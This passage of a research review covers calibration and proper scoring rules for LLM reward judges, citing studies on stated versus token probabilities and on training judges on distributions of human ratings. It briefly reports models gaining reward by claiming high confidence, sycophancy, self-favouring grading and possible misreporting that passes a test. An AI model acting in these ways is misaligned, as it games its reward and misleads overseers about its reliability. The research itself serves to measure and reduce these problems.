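The log score depends only on the probability of the correct score, so it gives all three the same grade. The Brier score gives the best grade to the judge that spreads its error across the wrong scores. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) also describes this preference. Only the ranked score gives the best grade to the judge whose doubt was between a 4 and a 5. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) recommends it for grading biomedical images for this reason. Gneiting and Raftery add that sensitivity to distance is especially desirable when forecasts tend to have several peaks, as B does.

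The ranked score favors symmetric predictions, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). If the correct score is 3, a judge that reports 25%, 50% and 25% on 2, 3 and 4 gets a penalty of 0.125. A judge that reports 50% on 3 and 50% on 4 gets 0.25, even though both judges put half their probability on the correct score and the other half one point away. This adds noise to comparisons based on a few examples, but the rule is still proper because an honest report has the lowest expected penalty.

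Some statisticians think a scoring rule should ignore how far a forecast was from the outcome. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability a forecaster gave to what happened should count, and *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against the ranked score for football results. All three rules have the same optimum, so the choice wouldn't matter with unlimited data and a judge that could represent any distribution. It matters when the judge will be wrong, because the developer then has to decide which errors are worse. For rewards, mistaking a 5 for a 1 does far more damage than mistaking it for a 4, so the ranked score seems the better default.

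### A calibrated judge can be useless

A proper score combines calibration with a second quality, informativeness, which is how well the judge separates cases that turn out differently. For the binary Brier score, the meteorologist Allan Murphy published an exact split in 1973:

average penalty = base-rate uncertainty + miscalibration − informativeness

The first term is the base rate (the overall frequency) times one minus the base rate, and no judge can change it. Calculating the other terms requires grouping the cases by the probability that the judge stated. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency. Informativeness is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the base rate.

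Suppose that half of 100 solutions are correct. One judge assigns every solution a 50% probability of being correct. A second assigns 80% to half of the solutions and 20% to the rest, and these probabilities match the fraction that is correct in each group. A third divides the solutions into the same two groups but assigns them 99% and 1%.

| Judge | Miscalibration | Informativeness | Average Brier penalty |
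|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every solution | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.196 |

The first judge is perfectly calibrated, but its judgments contain no information about any particular solution. Its reward is constant, so a policy trained on it with GRPO would learn nothing. The third judge is badly overconfident but still gets a better score than the first. Its overconfidence is also easy to correct, because a developer with enough graded examples can replace each 99% with 80%. Adjusting the first judge's probabilities in this way can't add the information it lacks.

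Brier made the same point with ten real forecasts of rain. His version of the score adds the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the binary figure. The forecaster scored 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have been perfectly calibrated but scored 0.42. Reports of a judge's calibration error should therefore always include a measure of how well the judge tells good responses from bad ones.

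### Five rules with the same optimum

Every strictly proper rule rewards the same report. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of rule still matters in training. They trained GPT-OSS-120B with five different rules to forecast news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election. The model read articles published before a cutoff date, reasoned in writing and stated a probability. The researchers had 8,041 questions whose outcomes were known by the time of training, and kept 965 of them for the final test. The runs differed only in the rule, and each used 200 training steps and eight forecasts per question.

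The rules were the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two members of the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability *p* given to the actual outcome by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). The beta rules are easiest to understand through a result described by Gneiting and Raftery. If many people each act when the forecast exceeds their own threshold, a proper rule for yes-or-no questions is equivalent to adding up the losses from their wrong decisions, with some weight on each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score puts much more weight near 0 and 1. Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight near 0.5, and Beta(2,8) puts more weight on low thresholds.

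In the table, expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, computed over ten bins. AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't.

| Training rule | Brier penalty | Log penalty | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
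| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

For comparison, 28.5% of the test events happened, so predicting 28.5% every time would give a Brier penalty of 0.204. All five rules improved on the original model. Most of the gain seems to have come from better calibration. With the log score, the calibration error fell by more than half, while the model became only slightly better at telling which events would happen.

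The rules can train different models because GRPO learns from differences between rewards within a group, and the size of those differences depends on the rule. When an event happens, a forecast of 15% beats a forecast of 5% by 0.18 under the Brier score, and 55% beats 45% by 0.10. Under the log score, the same gaps are 1.10 and 0.20, so mistakes at low probabilities count for far more. Under Beta(8,8), the reward gap between 5% and 15% is less than a hundredth of the gap between 45% and 55%. Only about a quarter of the training events happened, so most good forecasts were low, where Beta(8,8) gave almost no feedback. This probably explains why training with it produced poor calibration.

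The differences among the other four rules are less certain, because each main result comes from a single training run. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions three times each. The three Brier-trained models had Brier penalties from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider range than that across the four rules in the table. Averaged over the three runs, the log-trained models were slightly better even on the Brier score, at 0.1651 against 0.1662, and the AUC was the same. The log-trained models were still better calibrated, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066, though one of the three was no better than the Brier-trained models. The study supports avoiding a rule that ignores the range where most forecasts fall, but it doesn't establish which of the other rules is best. It didn't test the ranked score, because its questions had only two outcomes.

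Whether training divides advantages by the group's standard deviation may matter more than the choice of scoring rule. Turtel and colleagues left out this division to preserve the rule's incentives. Suppose the true probability is 30%, and the model makes a group of two forecasts, 30% and 10%. With the Brier score and no division, the honest 30% forecast gets an advantage of +0.16 if the event happens and −0.04 if it doesn't. Its average advantage is 0.3 × 0.16 − 0.7 × 0.04 = +0.02, so training favours the honest forecast. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the two advantages to +1 and −1. The average is then 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so training favours the 10% forecast.

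The same thing happens in larger groups when the forecasts are close together. Without the division, the average push on the forecast is proportional to *q* − *p*, which is zero when the report is honest. With the division, it is proportional to 2*q* − 1, which pushes every report towards 0 or 1, as the linear rule does. A developer who chooses a strictly proper rule can therefore lose its benefit if the training code later applies this division.

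### Does it help to tell the judge how it will be scored?

Experimenters who study people often announce a proper scoring rule and pay participants according to it. Stating the rule in a judge's prompt would be a convenient substitute if it had the same effect. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried this with medical questions in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Their first prompt described a patient and asked for the probability of a condition such as structural heart disease. A second version added that the answer would be evaluated by the squared difference between the estimate and the true outcome. They used 200 cases from each of four datasets and repeated each question five times.

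| Model | Typical variation between repeats of the ordinary prompt | Typical difference between the two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 |

For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, announcing the rule changed the answers no more than asking the same question again would have. Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the models, changed its answers much more, by 0.25 on the diabetes questions, where its repeated answers had varied by only 0.04. But these figures don't measure whether the answers moved closer to the truth. A model that changes its probabilities because of an added sentence may simply be sensitive to wording. A better test would be to announce the linear rule and check whether the model's answers move to 0 or 1.

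The null result for the stronger models may mean that they were already giving their best estimates, or that the announced penalty gave them no incentive. Yamin and colleagues note that it is hard to justify assuming that a language model wants any particular payoff, and hard to offer it one credibly. Training with a scoring rule doesn't require the model to want anything, because the penalty changes its weights directly.

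The study's main experiment tested whether the models' decisions contained information missing from their stated probabilities. In a separate conversation, each model had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability captures all the model's information about the diagnosis, then also knowing its decision shouldn't help predict the true diagnosis. A statistical test showed that it did help in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. The improvement was usually modest, with prediction error falling by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. A judge's written probabilities may therefore leave out some of what it could report. Yamin and colleagues also acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport and still pass the test.

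### What counts as the outcome

All of these rules compare the report with an outcome. For a mathematics problem with an answer key, the outcome is whether the answer is correct. For a matter of taste, a rating from one randomly chosen person is enough. For the poem whose readers are split between 1 and 5, the expected ranked penalty against a single reader's rating is 1 for a judge that reports B and 2 for a judge that reports A. If the training data covers many poems, nobody has to measure the full distribution of opinion on any one of them.

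The distribution the judge learns also depends on which outcome it is scored against. Suppose the developer collects a hundred ratings of the poem and stores only their average, which is 3. Scored against that 3, report A gets a ranked penalty of 0 and report B gets 1. The rule is still strictly proper, but it now rewards forecasting the average and penalizes reporting the readers' disagreement. Many datasets keep only an average or a majority verdict, so a judge can't learn the spread of opinion from them.

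Much of the work that needs a reward judge has no such outcome. Peer prediction partly addresses this by scoring each report against other people's reports instead of the truth. Early versions required whoever ran the scheme to know the respondents' shared prior beliefs. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, removes that requirement by asking each respondent for both an answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer.

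Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use a version in which the score, now a reward, is the sum of two parts:

information score = ln(actual share of respondents who gave the same answer / predicted share)

prediction score = Σ *x*ₖ ln(*y*ₖ / *x*ₖ)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. In the prediction score, *x*ₖ is the actual share of respondents who gave answer *k*, and *y*ₖ is the share this respondent predicted. The prediction score is a log score with the other respondents' answers as the outcome. It reaches its maximum of 0 when the prediction is exact.

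The information score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 60% of respondents call a proof flawed, but the average prediction for that answer was 45%. Each respondent who called it flawed scores ln(0.60/0.45) = +0.29. If the other 40% call it sound and the average prediction for that was 50%, they each score ln(0.40/0.50) = −0.22. This favours honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about the opinions of others. Someone who has noticed a flaw has a reason to think others noticed it too, while those who missed it don't. The average prediction combines the predictions of both groups, so those who saw the flaw should expect "flawed" to be more common than predicted.

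The guarantee that honesty is rewarded depends on strong assumptions. The respondents must have the same prior beliefs, form their opinions independently given the true spread of opinion, and reason correctly about what their own opinion implies. Different opinions must lead to different expectations about the group, and the group must be large. Even then, other patterns of reporting are also stable. If everyone reports the opposite of what they think and predicts accordingly, they score exactly as much as they would by being honest. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts it with certainty, everyone scores zero.

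Mytsyk and colleagues used the score as a GRPO reward to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt the user's stated opinion. They treated 64 responses from a single model as the respondents. On 100 test questions, the share of true-or-false answers that SmolLM3-3B changed under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The training did not use the correct answers. But the same reward had little effect on three of the four other models they tried on these questions.

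The theory also probably doesn't explain the success. Training on the prediction score alone worked nearly as well, even though that score doesn't depend on the answer a response gives. Training on the information score alone made the model give the same answer to nearly everything. A variant called Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which keeps its guarantee in small groups, did not significantly reduce sycophancy.

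These experiments trained a model to answer questions, not to grade. The method is harder to apply to a reward judge because 64 copies of one model are not 64 independent readers. It rewards their shared belief, whether or not that belief is correct. If every copy misses the same error in a proof, all of them will call the proof sound and predict that the others will too. Each will earn a reward of zero, so training will leave the judge's confident mistake uncorrected. Human respondents would make the independence assumption more plausible, but a developer who can recruit many people to grade a response could also use their ratings as the outcome for an ordinary scoring rule.

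## Are stated probabilities or token probabilities better calibrated?

Neither is better calibrated in general. Early studies reached opposite conclusions, and in a 2026 experiment the better-calibrated method often changed when researchers used a different prompt to read the token probabilities of the same answers. For judges that reason before giving a verdict, the limited evidence favours stated probabilities, although these are usually too high. Almost all of this research concerns the single probability that an answer or verdict is correct, not a distribution over scores.

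Model makers rarely publish calibration results, so developers have to measure calibration themselves. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed public reports on nine models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

### Measuring calibration

To draw a reliability diagram, a researcher sorts a judge's verdicts into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

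The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin. In this invented example, a judge has given 100 verdicts.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 | 0 |

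The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.09.

The choice of bins can change the ECE. Suppose another judge gives 50 verdicts at 82% confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 50 at 88% and gets 40 right. With bins ten points wide, all 100 verdicts share a bin with an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 85%, so the ECE is zero. With bins five points wide, it is 0.08. Very narrow bins inflate the ECE, because the accuracy in a bin with few verdicts will differ from the true rate by chance. If every bin held one verdict, a perfectly calibrated judge with confidence close to 80% throughout would have an ECE of about 0.32.

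The Kuiper statistic needs no bins. To compute it, a researcher sorts the verdicts by confidence and keeps a running total that starts at zero. For each verdict, the researcher subtracts the stated confidence and adds 1 if the verdict is correct. The statistic is the distance between the total's highest and lowest values, divided by the number of verdicts. In the last example, the total rises by 45 − 41 = 4 over the first group and falls by 4 over the second. Counting each group as one step, the statistic is 0.04, so it detects the error that the wide bins missed.

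The studies below use AUC to measure how well confidence separates correct answers or verdicts from incorrect ones, which neither of the other two measures captures.

### Early studies disagreed

Token probabilities looked reliable at first. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a 52-billion-parameter model a question and a proposed answer, then measured the probability it assigned to the option "True". These probabilities were well calibrated, and the task is close to a reward judge's. Calibration looked very poor in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people are likely to prefer, but dividing the logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

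Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, reported that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were usually better calibrated when they stated their confidence, often with half the calibration error. But Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, point out that Tian and colleagues had no access to token probabilities and estimated them from ten sampled answers. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, also compared stated confidence with agreement among sampled answers, and found agreement better. Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better than stated confidence for less common questions.

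All of these results concern confidence in one answer. The studies used different models, questions and prompts, so their results could disagree for many reasons.

### The same answers can give opposite results

Kim and Kang removed most of those differences by keeping the answers fixed. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of short-answer questions, which gave 20 combinations. In a single run, each model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then calculated the token probability of that guess in different contexts, such as after the original prompt or after only the question and the word "Answer:". For guesses of several tokens, they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

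| Confidence in the same answers | Average ECE | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The average ECE for token probabilities was almost the same under both prompts only because large changes in both directions cancelled out. Within individual combinations, the ECE gap between stated and token probabilities changed by an average of 0.287 between prompts, and in 8 of the 20 combinations, the prompt changed which readout was better calibrated. The mean token probability was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the original prompt. For a model that answers 30% of questions correctly, 15% is 15 points too low and 73% is 43 points too high. For a model that answers 70% correctly, they are 55 points too low and 3 points too high.

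The winner on AUC also changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, which a uniform rise in confidence could not explain because it would not affect AUC. Token probabilities ranked the answers better after the original prompt in all 20. The request for a probability made almost no difference to the ranking. Most of the improvement came from the instruction to give only a short guess, probably because a model may begin its reply to a bare question with a full sentence, so even a correct short guess gets a low probability.

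The rule for marking answers correct also mattered. Requiring an exact match changed the ECE gap by 0.181 after the bare question, but by only 0.005 after the original prompt. The number of bins did not matter here, since the winner on ECE changed in 8 combinations with any number from 5 to 50.

A judge that picks a score from a short list should be less sensitive to the prompt, because the format is fixed. When Kim and Kang used a multiple-choice format for two of the datasets, changing the prompt moved the ECE gap by less than 0.06 for four of the five models. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, the gap moved by 0.34 on one dataset and 0.15 on the other, so a developer should measure calibration with the exact prompt the judge will use in training.

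In another test, which is closer to grading, the researchers supplied an answer and had the model state only the probability that it was correct. Models rated correct answers just 5.6 points higher than plausible wrong answers from another model. On trivia questions, they rated a correct answer in its standard form 11 points higher than an accepted alternative name for the same thing. They also rated their own wrong answers about 4 points higher than other models' wrong answers, a bias that could matter where the policy also serves as the judge, as at DeepSeek.

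### Judges' confidence in their verdicts

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judges that reason in writing before deciding which of two responses is better. Three were general models (Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B), and three were the same models after training as judges. The other two were Llama Scout and GPT-OSS-20B, which use only part of their network for each token.

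The researchers compared three ways of estimating the probability that a judge's verdict was correct. The first was the confidence the judge stated, from 0 to 100. The second was the share of ten runs that gave the most common verdict. The third was a linear probe trained on the last token's hidden state in a middle layer. They trained each probe with the Brier score on 4,000 labelled verdicts, half from questions with known answers and half from human preferences. For the preferences, a verdict counted as correct if it matched the person's choice.

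The table gives ECE averaged over the eight judges. The researchers trained the probe on examples from PPE and tested it on held-out PPE examples. The training data included no examples from JudgeBench or RewardBench.

| Test set | Average accuracy | Stated | Ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, known answers | 58–79% by subset | 0.140 | 0.174 | 0.055 |
| PPE, human preferences | 63% | 0.162 | 0.191 | 0.078 |
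| JudgeBench | 67% | 0.154 | 0.190 | 0.089 |
| RewardBench | 86% | 0.041 | 0.090 | 0.132 |

On the first three sets, the probe had a lower ECE than stated confidence for every judge, although the two were nearly tied for GPT-OSS-20B on JudgeBench. Repeated runs took ten times as much compute and did worse than stated confidence on average. They tended to make the Llama judges overconfident and the Qwen judges underconfident. Results were similar on the Kuiper statistic, which the researchers weighted towards confident verdicts.

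On RewardBench the result reversed, and stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe for all eight judges. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to RewardBench being easy. A judge that states 90% confidence for nearly every comparison looks calibrated on a set where it is right about 90% of the time. The probe was trained on harder comparisons, and its probabilities remained cautious. The researchers argue that caution is desirable where confident mistakes do serious harm, which is reasonable, but the probe's probabilities were still wrong on the easier set. A developer would need labels from the new task to correct them.

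The probe's advantage was mostly in calibration. On JudgeBench, it ranked verdicts better than stated confidence did for six of the seven judges with reported AUCs, but its AUC was more than two percentage points higher for only one. The probe was also trained on 4,000 labels, while stated confidence used none. Adjusting the stated figures with the same labels might have closed much of the gap in ECE.

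In the same AUC comparison, a measure based on the judge's highest token probabilities did worse than stated confidence for all seven judges, and was below or barely above chance for five. That fits the earlier finding that little uncertainty remains in the final token probabilities once a judge has reasoned. But the measure probably covers the whole written output, so the comparison doesn't directly test the verdict token's probability.

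### Asking for a probability for every answer

A model that gives only one confidence figure doesn't have to consider other answers. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) tested whether it helps to ask the model for every possible answer, with probabilities that sum to 1. They used the highest probability as the model's confidence. For open-ended questions, the model could also assign probability to "None of the above".

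The table covers three sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | ECE, one confidence | ECE, full distribution | AUC, one confidence | AUC, full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.425 | 0.202 | 0.658 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.313 | 0.171 | 0.656 | 0.680 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.136 | 0.648 | 0.760 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.241 | 0.143 | 0.689 | 0.733 |

The distribution reduced the ECE of every model by at least 40% and had little effect on accuracy. On open-ended questions, the reduction was about half to two thirds. Asking for the two best guesses helped less. The distribution was still better calibrated after reinforcement learning with a Brier penalty, when Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.180 with the distribution and 0.318 with a single confidence.

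Much of the improvement seems to come from requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, since listing several alternatives then leaves less probability for the model's top answer. Without that requirement, the ECE of Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions rose to 0.391. When a program divided the probabilities by their total, the ECE fell to 0.145, lower than when the model had to make them sum to 1 itself. But the AUC was slightly worse, at 0.645.

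The method failed on olympiad mathematics. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 73% to 67% and its ECE rose from 0.239 to 0.305, although reinforcement learning largely reversed both changes. Wang, Ma and Liu attribute the failure to the chain of calculations, which leads to one answer and leaves the model with no plausible alternatives to list. A judge with a scale from 1 to 5 doesn't have this problem, because the scale supplies the alternatives. The results are encouraging for judges, but they come from models answering questions, and the researchers checked only the highest probability in each distribution.

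### Why preference training can raise stated confidence

Reward models may contribute to LLMs' overconfidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) added a stated confidence from 0 to 10 to the better and worse responses in RewardBench, then compared copies of the same response that differed only in that number. For the better responses, the reward model ArmoRM scored the high-confidence copy higher 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy higher 89 times. For the worse responses, the counts were 2,598 and 374. A second model, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, had a weaker form of the same bias.

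The bias was strong enough to reverse many of ArmoRM's quality judgments. ArmoRM normally preferred the worse response in 231 of 2,968 pairs. When the worse response claimed high confidence and the better one claimed low confidence, it preferred the worse one in 1,754 of 2,952. A policy trained on such rewards can get higher rewards by always claiming high confidence.

The effect on calibration is less clear. Leng and colleagues conclude that training with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, makes calibration worse. Yet ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons for Llama-3-8B and rose slightly in most for Mistral-7B. Changes in accuracy explain some of this. On school mathematics problems that Llama solved with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, or about 98.5%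 before training and 99.6% after. Its calibration improved because it solved more problems while its confidence stayed near 100%.

The researchers propose two remedies. One trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. Compared with the unmodified reward model, this cut Llama's ECE on the mathematics problems by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. The other leaves the reward model unchanged but adjusts its scores, so that confidence raises the score of responses with above-average rewards and lowers the score of the rest.

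### How a model produces a stated probability

Asking a model to state a probability would add nothing to reading its logits if the model were only putting a token probability into words. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stated probabilities are more than that by altering hidden states inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as it rated its answers to trivia questions.

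The researchers used a prompt with a line break after the answer and a request for a confidence rating later on. They copied the model's hidden state at the line break from a question with low confidence to one with high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying between two questions with similar confidence caused no such shift. The model had therefore computed an assessment of its answer before it processed the request for a rating, and it retrieved that assessment later.

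Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence thus draws on information that the token probabilities lack. However, it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Since the two contain partly different information, combining them might work better than using either alone.

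Kumaran and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. All of these models rated their own short answers, and a judge grading another model's essay may work differently.

### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

A developer with labelled examples can often correct a judge's probabilities without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number, *T*, chosen to give the best log score on the examples. For a yes-or-no verdict, this is the same as dividing the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by *T*. With Kadavath and colleagues' value of 2.5, 95% becomes 76%, 80% becomes 64%, and 50% doesn't change.

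Platt scaling uses two numbers:

corrected probability = σ(*a* × log-odds + *b*)

The number *a* stretches or compresses the probabilities, and *b* shifts them all up or down. With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = −0.5, 95% becomes 66% and 50% becomes 38%. The shift can correct a judge that is too generous overall, which temperature scaling cannot do because it always leaves 50% unchanged. Both methods also work on stated percentages if a program first replaces 100% with a figure such as 99%, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite.

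These methods fit only one or two numbers, so they should need far fewer labels than a probe, but the labels have to come from the same task and prompt. Kim and Kang fitted Platt scaling to token probabilities from one prompt and applied it to those from another. A correction fitted to the right prompt gave a Brier penalty of about 0.2. Using the other prompt's correction raised the penalty by 0.13 in one direction and 0.05 when the prompts were swapped.

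Neither method can correct a judge's ranking of responses. If the judge gives 90% to a wrong answer and 80% to a correct one, temperature scaling with *T* = 2.5 changes these to 71% and 64%, and the wrong answer still ranks first. The AUC does not change, and best-of-N selection picks the same response. If the judge gave both answers 90%, they remain tied. Improving the ranking requires new information, such as from a probe, further training, or a second judge.

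### Calibrating a distribution over scores

Most of these findings concern a model's confidence in its own answer. Radharapu and colleagues measured judges' confidence in a verdict, which is closer to what a reward judge needs but is still a single probability. Evidence on full score distributions is scarce. Even Li and colleagues' test against simulated raters covered only a choice between two responses.

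A judge can be calibrated on its most likely score but not on the other scores. Suppose that 60% of a batch of responses deserve a 4 and the rest deserve a 5. Two judges each put 60% on a 4 for every response, but the first puts the other 40% on a 5 and the second puts it on a 1. Both have an ECE of zero for their most likely score, but only the first judge's full distribution is calibrated. A developer can find the error by checking each cumulative probability separately. The second judge gives a 40% chance of a score of 3 or lower, but no response deserves one.

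Temperature scaling can change which response has the higher expected score, a side effect it doesn't have with a single probability. Suppose a judge gives response X a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 1, and gives response Y a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Their expected scores are 3.7 and 3.6. With *T* = 2.5, they become 3.12 and 3.54, so Y now ranks first. The developer chose *T* to improve calibration, so the new ranking could be better or worse than the old one. A developer who rescales a distribution should compare the new ranking with human ratings before using the rescaled scores as rewards.

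## How are judges trained to give better distributions?

Training can bring a judge's distribution much closer to its target, but the method depends on the labels available. If several people have rated each response, the judge can learn to match the spread of their ratings. One label per response is also enough if there are many responses and the developer rewards the judge with a proper scoring rule. Preference datasets often record only which of two responses someone preferred. This leaves much of the distribution's shape undetermined.

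### Several ratings for each response

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, train a judge's token probabilities to match the distribution of human ratings. The main part of their training penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the judge's distribution *q* is from the raters' distribution *p*:

KL divergence = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

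Suppose three of five raters give a response a 4 and the other two give it a 5. If the penalty is the KL divergence, a judge that reports 60% for 4 and 40% for 5 gets 0, and one that reports 90% and 10% gets 0.31. The KL divergence equals the judge's average log score over the five ratings, minus a term that doesn't depend on the judge. Minimizing it is therefore the same as training with the log score on every individual rating, and like the log score, it doesn't take into account how far a wrong score is from the right one.

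Chen and colleagues add a second penalty, the log score against the most common rating alone, to make training more stable. The best results came from weighting the first penalty at about 80% and the second at about 20%. This mixture is not a proper scoring rule for the raters' distribution. In the example, the penalty is lowest when the judge reports 68% for a 4 instead of the raters' 60%, because the target is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100%. Removing the second penalty made little difference to one of the two models they trained and made the other somewhat worse, so the stability seems to have been worth a small bias towards the most common rating.

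The third part of the method deals with noise in the ratings. If 60% of all possible raters would give a 4, the share among five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points. At each training step, the software therefore searches among distributions close to the observed ratings for the one farthest from the judge's current output, and trains the judge on that distribution instead of the observed one. If the judge gives too little probability to a 5, for example, the software might raise the target for a 5 from 40% to 50%. This is meant to make the judge do reasonably well on any distribution the few ratings could have come from.

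The table gives the average KL divergence for Qwen2.5-7B on held-out examples. The figures come from an earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025). In SNLI and MNLI, five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. SummEval contains ratings of news summaries from 1 to 5, and MT-Bench contains preferences between chatbot responses.

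| Dataset | Untrained | Trained on most common rating | Trained on all ratings | All ratings, with altered targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| MNLI | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| SummEval | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| MT-Bench | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

When each item had five ratings, training on all of them more than halved the divergence that remained after ordinary training. Accuracy in predicting the most common rating hardly changed, so the judge got better at predicting disagreement. On MT-Bench, using all the ratings had almost no effect. The dataset guarantees only one rating per comparison, and with one rating, the full distribution and the most common rating are the same. The improvement there came entirely from altering the targets, which probably made the judge less overconfident.

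Temperature scaling might have achieved some of this, since training on the most common rating makes a judge too certain, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare against it. They acknowledge that a judge's written explanation supports only one sampled score, not the whole distribution, and that most datasets have only one annotation per item.

### One label for each response

As with the poems discussed earlier, a judge can learn the spread of opinion from single ratings if it sees many similar items. Li and colleagues used this to train judges that write out the probability, *p*, that the second of two responses is better. The label *y* is 1 if the rater preferred the second response and 0 otherwise. They tested two rewards, here with higher values being better:

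Brier reward = 1 − (*p* − *y*)²

log reward = *y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

For the log reward, the software first limits *p* to between 0.001 and 0.999 so that the reward can't be infinitely negative. If it can't find a probability in the judge's output, it gives the same reward as for being certain and wrong, which is 0 under the Brier version and ln 0.001, about −6.9, under the log version, so the judge can never gain by writing something unreadable.

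The researchers trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B with GRPO. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would push the probabilities towards 0 and 1, as described earlier, so a developer who copies the method should leave it out. The next table compares the trained judges with untrained ones on 1,000 new comparisons. Squared error is the average squared gap between the judge's probability and the share of ten raters who preferred the second response.

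| Method | Gemma: squared error | Gemma: ECE | Qwen: squared error | Qwen: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
| Token probability | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Token probability with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Fine-tuned on ten-label averages | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Trained with log reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.147 |
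| Trained with Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

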